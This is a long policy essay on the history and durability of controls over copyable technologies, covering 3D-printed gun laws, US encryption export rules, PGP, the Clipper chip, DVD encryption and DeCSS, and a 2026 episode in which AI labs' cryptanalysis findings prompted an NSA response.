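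### 3D printers and guns

Unlike a counterfeit banknote, a printed gun does not have to pass as genuine to be useful. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by the law student Cody Wilson, published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of plastic. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department told the group to take the files down, because putting them online might count as exporting arms without a licence, but by then other sites had copies.

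Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the files were speech. The courts refused to suspend the government's order while the case went on, but in 2018 the government settled and agreed to let the group publish. Several states challenged the settlement in court, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked it the day before the planned release. In 2020 the federal government moved most such files to a different set of export rules, which still require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files openly. In February 2026 a federal appeals court sided with New Jersey in a separate dispute with Defense Distributed. States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* reports that the court held that the First Amendment does not protect purely functional computer code.

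These cases settled some of what a company may put on its website, but they had little effect on copies already in private hands. Meanwhile, 3D printers became common. Bill Decker, head of the Association of 3D Printing, estimates that the number worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million now, and some cost only a few hundred dollars. *'It's not going to work'* (Lieb, 2026) reports this estimate alongside federal figures on privately made guns that police recovered in crimes and submitted for tracing, which rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. The Justice Department did not say how many of these guns came from 3D printers, and people also assemble untraceable "ghost guns" from kits.

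Most state laws on the subject apply to the people who make the guns or share the files. Legislators in Washington State considered both approaches in 2026. A bill requiring blocking features in every 3D printer sold there died on 12 March, according to BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026). Twelve days later the governor signed a law aimed at people who print guns, which Everytown's *Washington Governor Signs Landmark Bill to Address Threat of 3D-Printed Ghost Guns* (2026) celebrated as a landmark. (Everytown is a gun control group.)

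A New York bill introduced in 2023, and again in 2025, would have required a background check to buy certain 3D printers. In March 2025 Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, asked Creality, a large Chinese manufacturer, to install gun-detection software voluntarily. New York then passed, as part of its 2026 budget, the country's first requirement that 3D printers block the printing of guns. California's governor signed a second in September 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026).

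Both laws describe software that checks each design before printing and refuses to print guns or parts that convert guns to automatic fire. New York's also covers other major gun components. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains New York's requirements and lets the state build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, for developers to use. The companion provision, *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), contains the sales ban and a $5,000 penalty per product for gun businesses that break it. GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reprints the final California text.

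| | New York | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed | May 2026 | 26 September 2026 |
| Who judges feasibility | A working group of experts convened by the state | ASTM International, a private standards body, and then the state's Department of Justice |
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers |
| Main exemption | Licensed gunsmiths, with the attorney general's approval | Printers used only for entertainment props |
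| Sales ban starts | One year after the state issues rules | One year after the state issues standards |
| If blocking proves infeasible | No rules until the working group changes its view | No standards, and the state can stop checking after July 2029 |

If New York's working group and agencies take all the time the law gives them, the ban will start in about 2029. California's could take longer because its Department of Justice has up to two years to issue standards after it finds that ASTM has published its own, and the ban follows a year later. Neither state requires printers on sale to block anything yet. Morales (2026) notes in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* that California's law also exempts existing machines.

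The California bill was originally much tougher, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show. Early drafts had the state certify detection software, banned the sale of printers without it from March 2029, and made it a crime to disable the blocking to make guns. The Senate removed the crime in July 2026. In August it removed the fixed date for the ban, made the requirement depend on ASTM, and dropped an exemption for industrial machines. Kerry Stevenson, who edits a 3D-printing news site, suspected in *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* that senators thought the idea unworkable but did not want to be seen voting against it.

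Stevenson's main objection is that gun parts often have the same shape as harmless objects, so no software can reliably tell them apart. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, concludes that ASTM will never issue a standard and that the law will never take effect. An employee of Physna, an Ohio company that develops shape-matching technology, told Lieb that the method was mature and ready for this use. Physna has an obvious interest in saying so, but software that compares shapes does exist, and the dispute is about how many mistakes people will accept.

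Even a small error rate could block many harmless objects. If 3 million printers each ran one job a week and the software wrongly refused one job in a thousand, it would block about 156,000 harmless objects a year. Rory Mir of the EFF gives the example of an S-shaped wall hook that resembles a part for turning a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. Loosening the software to allow such objects would also let more gun parts through. Banknote detection mostly avoids this problem because central banks put a mark in the notes for the software to find, but gun designers have no reason to put one in their files.

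Mir (2026), in *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder*, calls the New York requirement surveillance and censorship. Mir also worries about privacy, since a printer might have to send each design to an outside service for checking, and warns that other states may copy the requirement before anyone has seen it work. According to Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, New York and California together could push manufacturers to add blocking to printers for every market, so other states may not need to pass their own laws. The National Rifle Association objects that the laws restrict only people who obey them.

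Supporters can reasonably reply that a block might stop a teenager with a new printer and no particular expertise. Police in Maryland found a 3D printer and several guns at the homes of two high school students who had brought guns to school, according to States Newsroom. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, goes much further, claiming in *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026) that the bill "stops these weapons at the source". But even Decker, whose association supports both laws, told Lieb that blocking would not work and that the legislation was mostly a political statement.

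Other researchers are working on ways to trace printed guns. An Australian team reported in the journal *Forensic Chemistry* in 2026 that some filaments, the plastic that printers melt and lay down in layers, have distinct chemical signatures. Investigators might use these to link a seized gun to the material it was made from, or to connect guns from different cases. Tracing would not interfere with the printing of harmless objects, but it could help only after someone had made a gun.

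## Export controls on encryption and copy protection on discs

Inspectors can at least examine typewriters, disc factories and 3D printers, because they are physical machines. In the 1990s, the US government tried to control encryption software, which ran on any computer, while film studios and electronics companies tried to keep a few secret numbers inside licensed DVD players. Anyone who obtained the software or the numbers could share them over the internet for almost nothing.

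### Encryption as a munition

Until late 1996, the US Munitions List included encryption along with tanks and missiles, so companies needed the State Department's permission to sell it abroad. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the list covered products with keys longer than 40 bits.

A key is the secret number that scrambles and unscrambles a message, and a 40-bit key is a string of forty ones and zeros. An eavesdropper with no better method can try every possible key until the message makes sense. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, so a 128-bit key has 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key.

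| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 2^56, about 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^22 years |

Few people had a machine that fast in the early 1990s, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and advised on export licences, presumably had one. Others soon had enough computing power too. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a couple of larger computers to break the 40-bit encryption on a message from Netscape's browser in eight days. In 1998 the EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

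Netscape offered a 128-bit browser in North America and a 40-bit one everywhere else. Americans had to confirm where they lived before they could download the strong version, and many didn't bother. In 1996, the international edition of Lotus Notes, an IBM program for office email, used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of those bits with each message in a form that only the NSA could unlock. The agency had to guess only the other 40 bits, while everyone else had to search about 17 million times as many keys.

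### PGP, on disk and on paper

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files, in June 1991. He had rushed to finish it because a pending Senate bill urged makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read people's messages. Friends helped him distribute the program online, and it soon reached other countries.

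Zimmermann's own cipher in that first version turned out to be weak. For version 2.0, released in 1992, he and programmers in New Zealand and Europe replaced it with a Swiss cipher that used 128-bit keys. By then the export rules were protecting very little, since people outside the United States were helping to write the program and had supplied its most important part.

Federal prosecutors nevertheless investigated Zimmermann for about three years over the possible illegal export of a munition. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

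The export rules did not treat printed books as munitions. In 1994 the State Department decided that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* could be exported freely, but that a floppy disk containing the book's source code could not. Zimmermann's company took advantage of this in 1997 by publishing the source code of PGP 5.0 in twelve volumes, with more than 6,000 pages, and shipping them to Europe. Volunteers there scanned the pages, corrected the errors and put a working program online.

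This took much more work than smuggling the program abroad, which would have taken minutes. But the company wanted to stay within the law, and the books gave foreign users a version whose export nobody could prosecute.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a chip for telephones that would give people strong encryption while letting the police listen in. It used Skipjack, an NSA cipher with 80-bit keys, and the government kept a copy of each chip's own key.

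Two federal agencies each held one half of that copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Officers with legal authority to tap the call could read the chip's serial number from this block, collect both halves of the chip's key and decrypt the conversation.

The administration kept Clipper voluntary. It hoped that government purchases would make the chip cheap and common, and it offered easy export approval for products that used it. AT&T put the chip in a secure telephone, but few customers outside government wanted one. Foreign buyers had even less reason to want a phone whose keys the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own laboratories, showed that a user could get the strong encryption while making the police's access useless. The scheme had effectively ended by 1996.

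The administration then tried to use export licences to get similar access. In late 1996 it moved non-military encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department. According to the Federalist Society's account, companies could now export 56-bit products, but only if they submitted a plan to develop and sell products with "recovery features", which would let somebody other than the user retrieve the key. This came close to classic producer control, because the government was offering companies a foreign market in return for changing what they made.

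### Bernstein and the foreign competition

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. The State Department told him that he needed a licence as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code was speech and that the licence was a prior restraint, meaning that it required official permission before publication. (English printers had worked under such a rule until 1695.)

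A federal judge agreed with him, and so did a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court, by two votes to one, in May 1999. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. Later that year the full court decided to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's opinion. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the main question. *Junger v. Daley* is a better authority for the principle that code is speech than *Bernstein v. United States*, which people often cite. In *Junger*, a different appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, though it left open how far the government could still regulate that code.

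Meanwhile, American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 of the 805 used strong ciphers. The paper also found that development was spreading to new countries, and that email and private-network products were growing especially fast along with the internet.

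Congress received these findings in June 1999. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says the work arguably led to changes in the export rules. The university hosted the survey and so had an interest in crediting it, but 805 foreign products were hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States controlled the supply. In 2016 Schneier and two colleagues repeated the survey and found 865 products worldwide, 546 of them from outside the United States.

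### The liberalization of 2000

The US government had tried to get its allies to adopt similar limits. In 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to cover encryption above certain key lengths. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, explain that the agreement had limited force because each member decides for itself how to apply the shared control list and can approve a sale without the others' consent. China and Israel never joined the arrangement.

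Congress did not settle the matter either. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes several bills from 1999, including the PROTECT Act, which a Senate committee approved without amendment. None of the bills advanced further. In 2000, the European Union abolished its controls on encryption exports between member countries, and the United States eventually followed by freeing its exports to the EU and several other allies.

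The biggest American change took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could then sell ordinary retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining controls, which were the review before sale, reports after export, and licensing that let the government examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". Some of these rules are still in force, but they now mostly require paperwork from companies that sell strong encryption everywhere.

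Ruohonen and Kimppa, drawing on the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, attribute the change to the end of the Cold War, growing demand for commercial computing and the deregulation of finance and technology. Cryptographers had also shown publicly that the permitted keys were weak. It is hard to say how much PGP contributed. It proved that individuals could get around the rules, but the government had known that since 1991 and kept the rules for most of another decade. The government probably found banks and software companies with foreign customers harder to ignore.

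### Failure or a useful delay?

Lessig noted that the export controls never stopped determined people from getting strong encryption. Hoffman's survey showed that they also failed to keep production in the United States.

Export controls had much more effect on ordinary users, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, phone or office software and rarely replace it. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by the civil liberties groups of the Global Internet Liberty Campaign, still called export controls the "most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption".

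The rules also affected Americans, even though they could legally use encryption of any strength at home. A National Research Council committee concluded in 1996 that export controls had made strong products less available inside the United States, because companies disliked maintaining two versions and sometimes sold the weak one to everybody. Netscape released its first encrypted browser in late 1994, so the delay in strong encryption for browsers outside North America was around five years. The delay for other products is unknown, because nobody knows what companies would have built without the rules, and encryption was also slow and inconvenient on the computers of the time.

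Whether the delay was worthwhile depends partly on intelligence that remains secret. The NSA may have learned a great deal from weakly encrypted traffic in the 1990s. But the government also kept American businesses and their foreign customers using some of that weak encryption, which left them more vulnerable to theft.

Some of the harm came much later. Programmers had built weak "export" modes into the standard that protects web traffic so that domestic and exported software could communicate. Many servers still supported those modes 15 years after the rules ended. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker on the network make some browsers and servers use an export mode even though both supported stronger encryption. The export mode relied on a 512-bit RSA key. RSA keys need to be longer than ordinary keys because an attacker can find them by factoring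 a large number, which is much easier than trying every possible key. The researchers broke a 512-bit key in about seven hours, using roughly $100 of rented computing.

More than a third of web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable to the attack, including the NSA's public website. Two months later another team described Logjam, a similar flaw in a different export mode, which affected about 8 percent of the million most popular sites. Hardly anyone still had a reason to use these modes, but they remained because removing them took work and keeping them had seemed harmless.

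### Weaknesses that AI models found in 2026

The export rules restricted encryption tools. In 2026, researchers at a few AI companies were using their own models to find ways to break such tools, and the NSA became worried about these methods.

At first the companies published what they found. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a new method for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

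Later findings were more serious. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that officials saw no immediate threat but that researchers expected the attacks to improve. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed problem. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, records that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed on the problem, advised people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two methods that protect most of the web.

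VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and complete it.

Accounts differ on how the NSA responded. In early December, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptography research at the agency's request. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, adds Google. Its two anonymous sources say Google's research has been nearly at a standstill since November, and one of them dates Anthropic's pause to October. VandeHei is less sure that all of the companies complied.

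According to the same Reuters sources, the NSA is considering much broader rules. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies might have to show the agency any significant code-breaking result first and limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A mild precedent is a voluntary system from the early 1980s that let academic cryptographers send their papers to the NSA for comment before publication. A compulsory version would probably revive the question that the courts never fully settled in Bernstein's case.

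Anthropic and OpenAI replied on 5 December with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said they had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more accommodating on a podcast broadcast the next day, saying that decisions about who sees such work, and when, belong to the government.

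The argument in the joint statement came from Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports keeping dangerous findings private while defenders prepare, but distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less certain about which methods are safe. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though it is hard to see how that would bias her on this point.

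The joint statement contains the best evidence for her claim. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that a third could do the same with a similar model. One of the Reuters sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

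Secrecy has been slightly more effective than Soghoian suggests. British government mathematicians worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret. American academics independently published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977. IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish it until about 1990. These secrets lasted roughly four and sixteen years, but very few people outside government were working on cryptography in the 1970s, and none of them had AI models to help.

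A shorter delay could still be useful. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, so keeping an attack secret until then would protect their new traffic. Other organizations will take longer. Secrecy does much less for messages that have already been intercepted, because no upgrade can re-encrypt an adversary's copies. The NSA's advisory warned that adversaries are collecting such messages now. Keeping methods secret doesn't require anyone to stop looking for more weaknesses, and Goldwasser and the NSA seem to disagree most about whether to stop looking.

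### Licensing DVD players

When film studios started selling DVDs in the late 1990s, they scrambled the films with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Governments licensed the factories that pressed discs, but a private body of film and electronics companies licensed the players.

Each disc stored the key to its film, encrypted with a second key for the whole disc. It also stored about 400 copies of the disc key, one encrypted with each player key that the licensing body could issue. A player used its own secret key to decrypt one of these copies, used the disc key to decrypt the film's key, and then unscrambled the film.

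To get a player key, a manufacturer had to sign a contract agreeing to keep the key secret, prevent users from making digital copies, and respect region codes, which stopped a disc bought in one part of the world from playing in another. Manufacturers had little choice, since a player that couldn't read the studios' discs would have been hard to sell. The keys therefore gave the studios something close to a general power over the design of other companies' players, which copyright law did not give them.

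In October 1999 a short program called DeCSS appeared online. Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, had written it with two people he knew only through the internet. They had got a player key from a software DVD player whose maker had not hidden it well. Johansen said he wanted to watch films on a computer running Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player.

One key was enough because every disc had to work in every licensed player. The designers had planned for leaks by letting the studios make future discs that wouldn't work with a leaked key. But the player it came from would no longer play new discs, which would have annoyed the honest customers who owned it, and the millions of discs already in people's homes would have remained unprotected. CSS also used 40-bit keys, a choice usually attributed to the export rules, and its cipher was weaker than even that length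 suggests. Within weeks other programmers could recover the remaining keys without taking them from a player, so blocking a leaked key no longer mattered.

The high-definition discs that followed used much stronger encryption, and their keys were easier to replace. People extracted keys from software players within about a year of the first discs going on sale. The licensing body cancelled those keys in 2007, but others soon appeared online. Each replacement took the studios some effort and protected only discs released afterward.

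### What the courts did about DeCSS

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 had made it illegal in the United States to distribute tools for breaking copy protection. Eight film studios used it to sue Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine *2600* had posted DeCSS. They won in 2000, and the appeals court upheld the order against Corley in 2001. The judges accepted that code was speech but held that Congress could restrict this code's function of unlocking films. The order also barred the magazine from deliberately linking to other sites that had the program.

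Legal action under other laws was less successful. In California, the licensing body argued that DeCSS revealed its trade secrets. A state appeals court concluded in 2004 that so many people had already posted the program that the information was hardly secret anymore. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen with breaking into data he had no right to access. Courts acquitted him twice in 2003, reasoning that he had bought the discs and could watch them as he liked.

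American law remained useful against businesses. In 2004 a federal court stopped 321 Studios from selling its popular DVD-copying program, and the company closed that year. The licensing body spent a decade suing Kaleidescape, a licensed maker of expensive home film servers, for letting customers store copies of their DVDs. Kaleidescape agreed to stop in 2014. By then free DVD-copying programs had been online for years, so anyone willing to search for one could copy a disc, even though American shops could not sell such programs.

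### The darknet argument

In November 2002 four Microsoft engineers gave a general explanation of why this kind of protection fails. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, use "darknet" to mean all the ways in which people share copies without permission, including file-sharing networks, copied discs and passwords sent by email. (The word has since come to mean hidden parts of the internet.) Their argument has three premises:

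1. Some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link people to one another.

The first premise applies to DeCSS. A protected film has to reach the viewer's screen, so the viewer's equipment must contain whatever is needed to unlock it. Stronger protection reduces the number of people who can extract a clean copy, but not to zero when millions of people own the equipment. The second and third premises concern how the copy then spreads. Once one skilled person unlocks the film, everyone else can download the result without needing any skill or encountering the protection, so the number of people who can break the protection matters much less than whether anyone can.

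The engineers thought the darknet had weaknesses. Napster, the first popular music-sharing service, had depended on a central index of songs, and lawsuits had shut it down in 2001. Later networks had no central index, but most of their users shared nothing, so a few users supplied most of the files and made good targets for lawyers. *Microsoft examines the Darknet*, a summary from the time, lists global indexes among the weak points the paper identified. If lawyers attacked these, the engineers expected people to fall back on sharing among friends, which is slower but very hard to police. Biddle and colleagues predicted setbacks but concluded that "the darknet genie will not be put back into the bottle".

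They concluded from this that legal sellers were competing with the darknet, and that stronger copy protection could make the sellers' own product worse, since only paying customers had to put up with it. They argued that sellers should compete on price and convenience instead.

### Streaming as a test

Record companies first tried legal action. Between 2003 and 2008 they sued or threatened with lawsuits more than 30,000 Americans for sharing music, but file sharing went on much as before. US music sales fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to under $7 billion in 2014. Piracy caused some of the decline, though buyers were also replacing whole albums with single songs at 99 cents.

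Spotify, a Swedish company, launched in 2008 with a free version with adverts and a paid version without them. Users didn't have to search for a good copy of a song, wait for it or worry about viruses. In neighboring Norway, an Ipsos survey estimated that people illegally copied 1.2 billion songs in 2008 and 210 million in 2012, a fall of more than 80 percent. Illegal copying of films and television fell by about half over the same years.

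Those surveys relied on people admitting to piracy, and other things changed in Norway at the same time. Some better evidence comes from December 2007, when the American network NBC removed its programs from Apple's iTunes store after a disagreement over prices. Brett Danaher and colleagues found that piracy of NBC's programs then rose by about 11 percent relative to piracy of other networks' programs. The copy protection on NBC's programs had not changed, but many viewers had lost a convenient way to pay for them.

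The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found that Spotify reduced both piracy and paid downloads, and that the money it brought in roughly made up for the lost sales, so at first streaming did not make the record companies any richer. US music revenue reached $17.7 billion in 2024, a record before adjusting for inflation, but the $14.6 billion earned in 1999 was worth about $27 billion in 2024 money.

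The first premise of the darknet argument still holds in the streaming era. Netflix encrypts its films much better than the makers of DVDs did, yet pirated copies of new releases still appear online within hours. The third premise is stronger than it was in 2002 because connections have become far faster. Only the second premise needs amending, since many people who could copy a work won't bother if a legal service is cheap and easy enough. Biddle and his co-authors more or less said this themselves, so streaming is a poor counterexample to their paper, though it does count against the common reading that free copies must destroy the market.

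The amendment also applies only to works that somebody is willing to sell. A music fan could switch from file sharing to Spotify, but a French reader in 1770 who wanted a banned book attacking the Church had no approved edition to buy instead.

The effect can wear off. MUSO, a company that sells data on piracy, counted about 130 billion visits to piracy sites in 2020 and 229 billion in 2023, with television the largest category. Over those years prices rose and studios pulled their programs from Netflix to start their own services, so a household that wanted to watch everything legally needed several subscriptions. Music piracy remained a much smaller share of the total, probably because a single music subscription still covers nearly every song.

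## How long the historical controls lasted and why

English governments limited printing for well over a century, but DVD encryption kept ordinary people from copying films for only a few years. Few such controls ended on a particular day, so comparing them requires some arbitrary choices. In this table, "production spread" means that many people without a licence could make the restricted item, and "c." marks a date chosen by judgement.

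| Control | Began | Production spread | Stopped limiting most people | Legal test | Ordinary-user test | Determined-actor test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English press licensing | 1557 | c. 1645 | 1695 | Lapsed in 1695, after earlier gaps | Largely held | Failed |
| French book censorship | c. 1686 | Earlier, abroad | 1789 | Held until the Revolution | Partly held | Failed |
| Soviet photocopier restrictions | c. 1955 | c. 1990 | c. 1990 | Held until the last Soviet years | Held | Failed |
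| US encryption export controls | c. 1978 | 1991 | 2000 | Mostly lifted in 2000 | Held abroad | Failed |
| Romanian typewriter register | 1983 | Decades earlier | 1989 | Held until the revolution | Probably held | Unknown |
| DVD encryption | c. 1997 | 1999 | c. 2003 | Still in force | Failed | Failed |
| Hong Kong disc-factory licences | 1998 | c. 2002 | c. 2005 | Still in force | Failed | Failed |
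| Banknote detection in copiers | c. 2004 | c. 1995 | Still limits them | Still running, by agreement | Holds | Failed |

The table omits the American laws on gun-printing because their sales bans have not started. The French row begins with the cap on Paris printing shops, though royal censorship began earlier. The dates for discs are rough guesses at when home burners and copying programs became common.

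The starting date for encryption needs explaining because arms-export rules already covered it before the 1970s, but hardly anyone outside government wanted it until then. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a RAND study, describes how the NSA then began using those rules against public research and once warned an engineers' institute that a cryptography symposium would break them.

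England's result on the ordinary-user test is also debatable. Nipps (2014), in *Cum privilegio*, writes that more unregistered than registered titles reached the market just after the Licensing Act. But the historian Hannah Barker points out that England had no provincial newspapers before 1695 and more than twenty by the early 1720s.

### Have controls become shorter-lived?

The controls appear to have become shorter-lived. The English system lasted 138 years and the French one about 103, while the Soviet and American controls lasted roughly 35 and 22 years, and the next three only six or seven each. Counted from when production spread, the durations also fell, from about 50 years in England to nine for encryption and three or four for the two controls on discs. An obvious explanation is that copies became easier to distribute, since a programmer could post DeCSS from a bedroom instead of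 carrying books over a mountain as a smuggler had to.

Some of the decline comes from the way of counting, though. A control that began in 1998 cannot have lasted more than 28 years by 2026, however well it works, so any recent control that has already ended must have had a short life. Banknote detection may yet outlast the Stationers' monopoly. (Statisticians call this problem "censoring", which is confusing here.)

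The durations also depend on how the controls are grouped. The English row combines decrees, ordinances and acts, several of which lasted only a few years, but DVD encryption counts separately from the protection on the discs that followed. Counting all the studios' disc protection as one continuous effort would give it a duration of nearly thirty years so far on the legal test. The Romanian register ended because the government fell, so its duration is little evidence of how long it could have gone on limiting typists.

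These are only eight cases, and two of them concern the same plastic discs. A different eight could easily reverse the pattern. The controls' legal lifetimes show no clear trend. The evidence that controls on digital files quickly stop limiting ordinary users is slightly stronger, but it rests on very few examples.

### What helped some controls last

One person's success in defeating a control helped others far more with DVDs than with banknotes. Biddle and colleagues call a protection "break once, break everywhere" if someone who defeats it on one device can use the same knowledge on every other device of that kind. Their prime example was DVD encryption, and they noted that DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, had spread even on T-shirts. By contrast, a forger who gets a note past a cashier doesn't make forgery easier for others.

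Engineers can sometimes limit the damage when a control is broken. In 2002, satellite broadcasters changed their encryption keys every few seconds, but millions of homes might share each key. Biddle and colleagues observed that a broadcaster's exposure to piracy rose with the number of customers sharing a key, so cable companies, which could send different signals to smaller groups, were safer.

Controls also last longer when producers gain from enforcing them. Barker writes that after 1695, London printers called for regulation to continue to protect their trade. Makers of encryption software had reason to oppose the controls, because the rules lost them foreign customers. Vermeer thinks the encryption controls worked at first because the NSA and academics had agreed on a limited review of research, and broke down once businesses wanted encryption and felt shut out of the decisions.

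Frightening existing producers does less to control a technology once other people can make it. Wendy Seltzer, a lawyer who writes about copyright and censorship, argues that laws against breaking copy protection constrain industrial manufacturers but do little to stop pirates. Anyone large and central enough to sue is at risk, so the activity spreads out among smaller parties. An authority can therefore win most of its cases and still make the remaining producers harder to find.

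An authority has a better chance of controlling a technology if people also need something scarce to use it. Encryption had no such requirement, since a programmer with the design of a good cipher needed only an ordinary computer. Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a technology that does, although they are not copyable. Secrets about bomb design leaked and could not be recalled, but a country that knew the design still needed uranium or plutonium, which inspectors could track. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that ever acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up, though dozens have the ability to build them.

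*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It acknowledges that critics often object to the differences between the two technologies, but argues that an imperfect analogy can still help with policy. The analogy is useful here for a fairly narrow point: knowledge can spread widely without everyone being able to act on it.

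Foreign production, from the presses of Neuchâtel to overseas encryption software, greatly weakened the French and American controls. A control can also create its own foreign competition. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that the mere possibility of being cut off led Europe to fund its own satellites despite its alliance with Washington, and led China to build a system and Russia to revive an old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

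Another factor is whether ordinary people want what the rule forbids. Few owners of color printers want to print money, but nearly everyone likes films. Biddle and colleagues, writing about music and films, expected schemes that put watermark detectors in consumers' machines to fail, partly because a detector makes a machine less useful. Banknote detection works on much the same principle but has lasted for two decades. It doesn't make a copier any less useful to an office that has no intention of counterfeiting money.

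This last condition seems to have been unusually important for encryption. PGP was free from 1991, yet the export rules limited most foreign users for another nine years, largely because few of them cared enough about encryption to find a better program.

This explanation is untested. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only eight cases, so it would be easy to find a set of conditions that fits them by accident.

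### Missing successes and a doubtful ban

Failed controls leave better records than successful ones. A break such as DeCSS leads to lawsuits and newspaper stories, whereas a control that works may leave almost no record. The British and IBM discoveries in cryptography appear in histories only because they are no longer secret. Similar secrets that are still safe are missing from this comparison, so it probably makes control look less effective than it is.

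But historical accounts can also exaggerate how well controls worked. Many books report that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the Ottoman Empire in 1485 and that Muslims there could not lawfully print until 1727. Such a ban would have lasted 242 years, about a century longer than the English system.

In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, the historian Kathryn Schwartz (2017) treats the Ottoman ban on printing as an early modern European rumor that Ottoman writers adopted in the nineteenth century and later historians repeated. According to her former teacher Ann Blair (2023), modern accounts mention four bans, but Schwartz found evidence for only two decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. The 1588 decree protected European merchants who sold Arabic books in the empire, and the 1727 decree allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika to set up a press in Istanbul.

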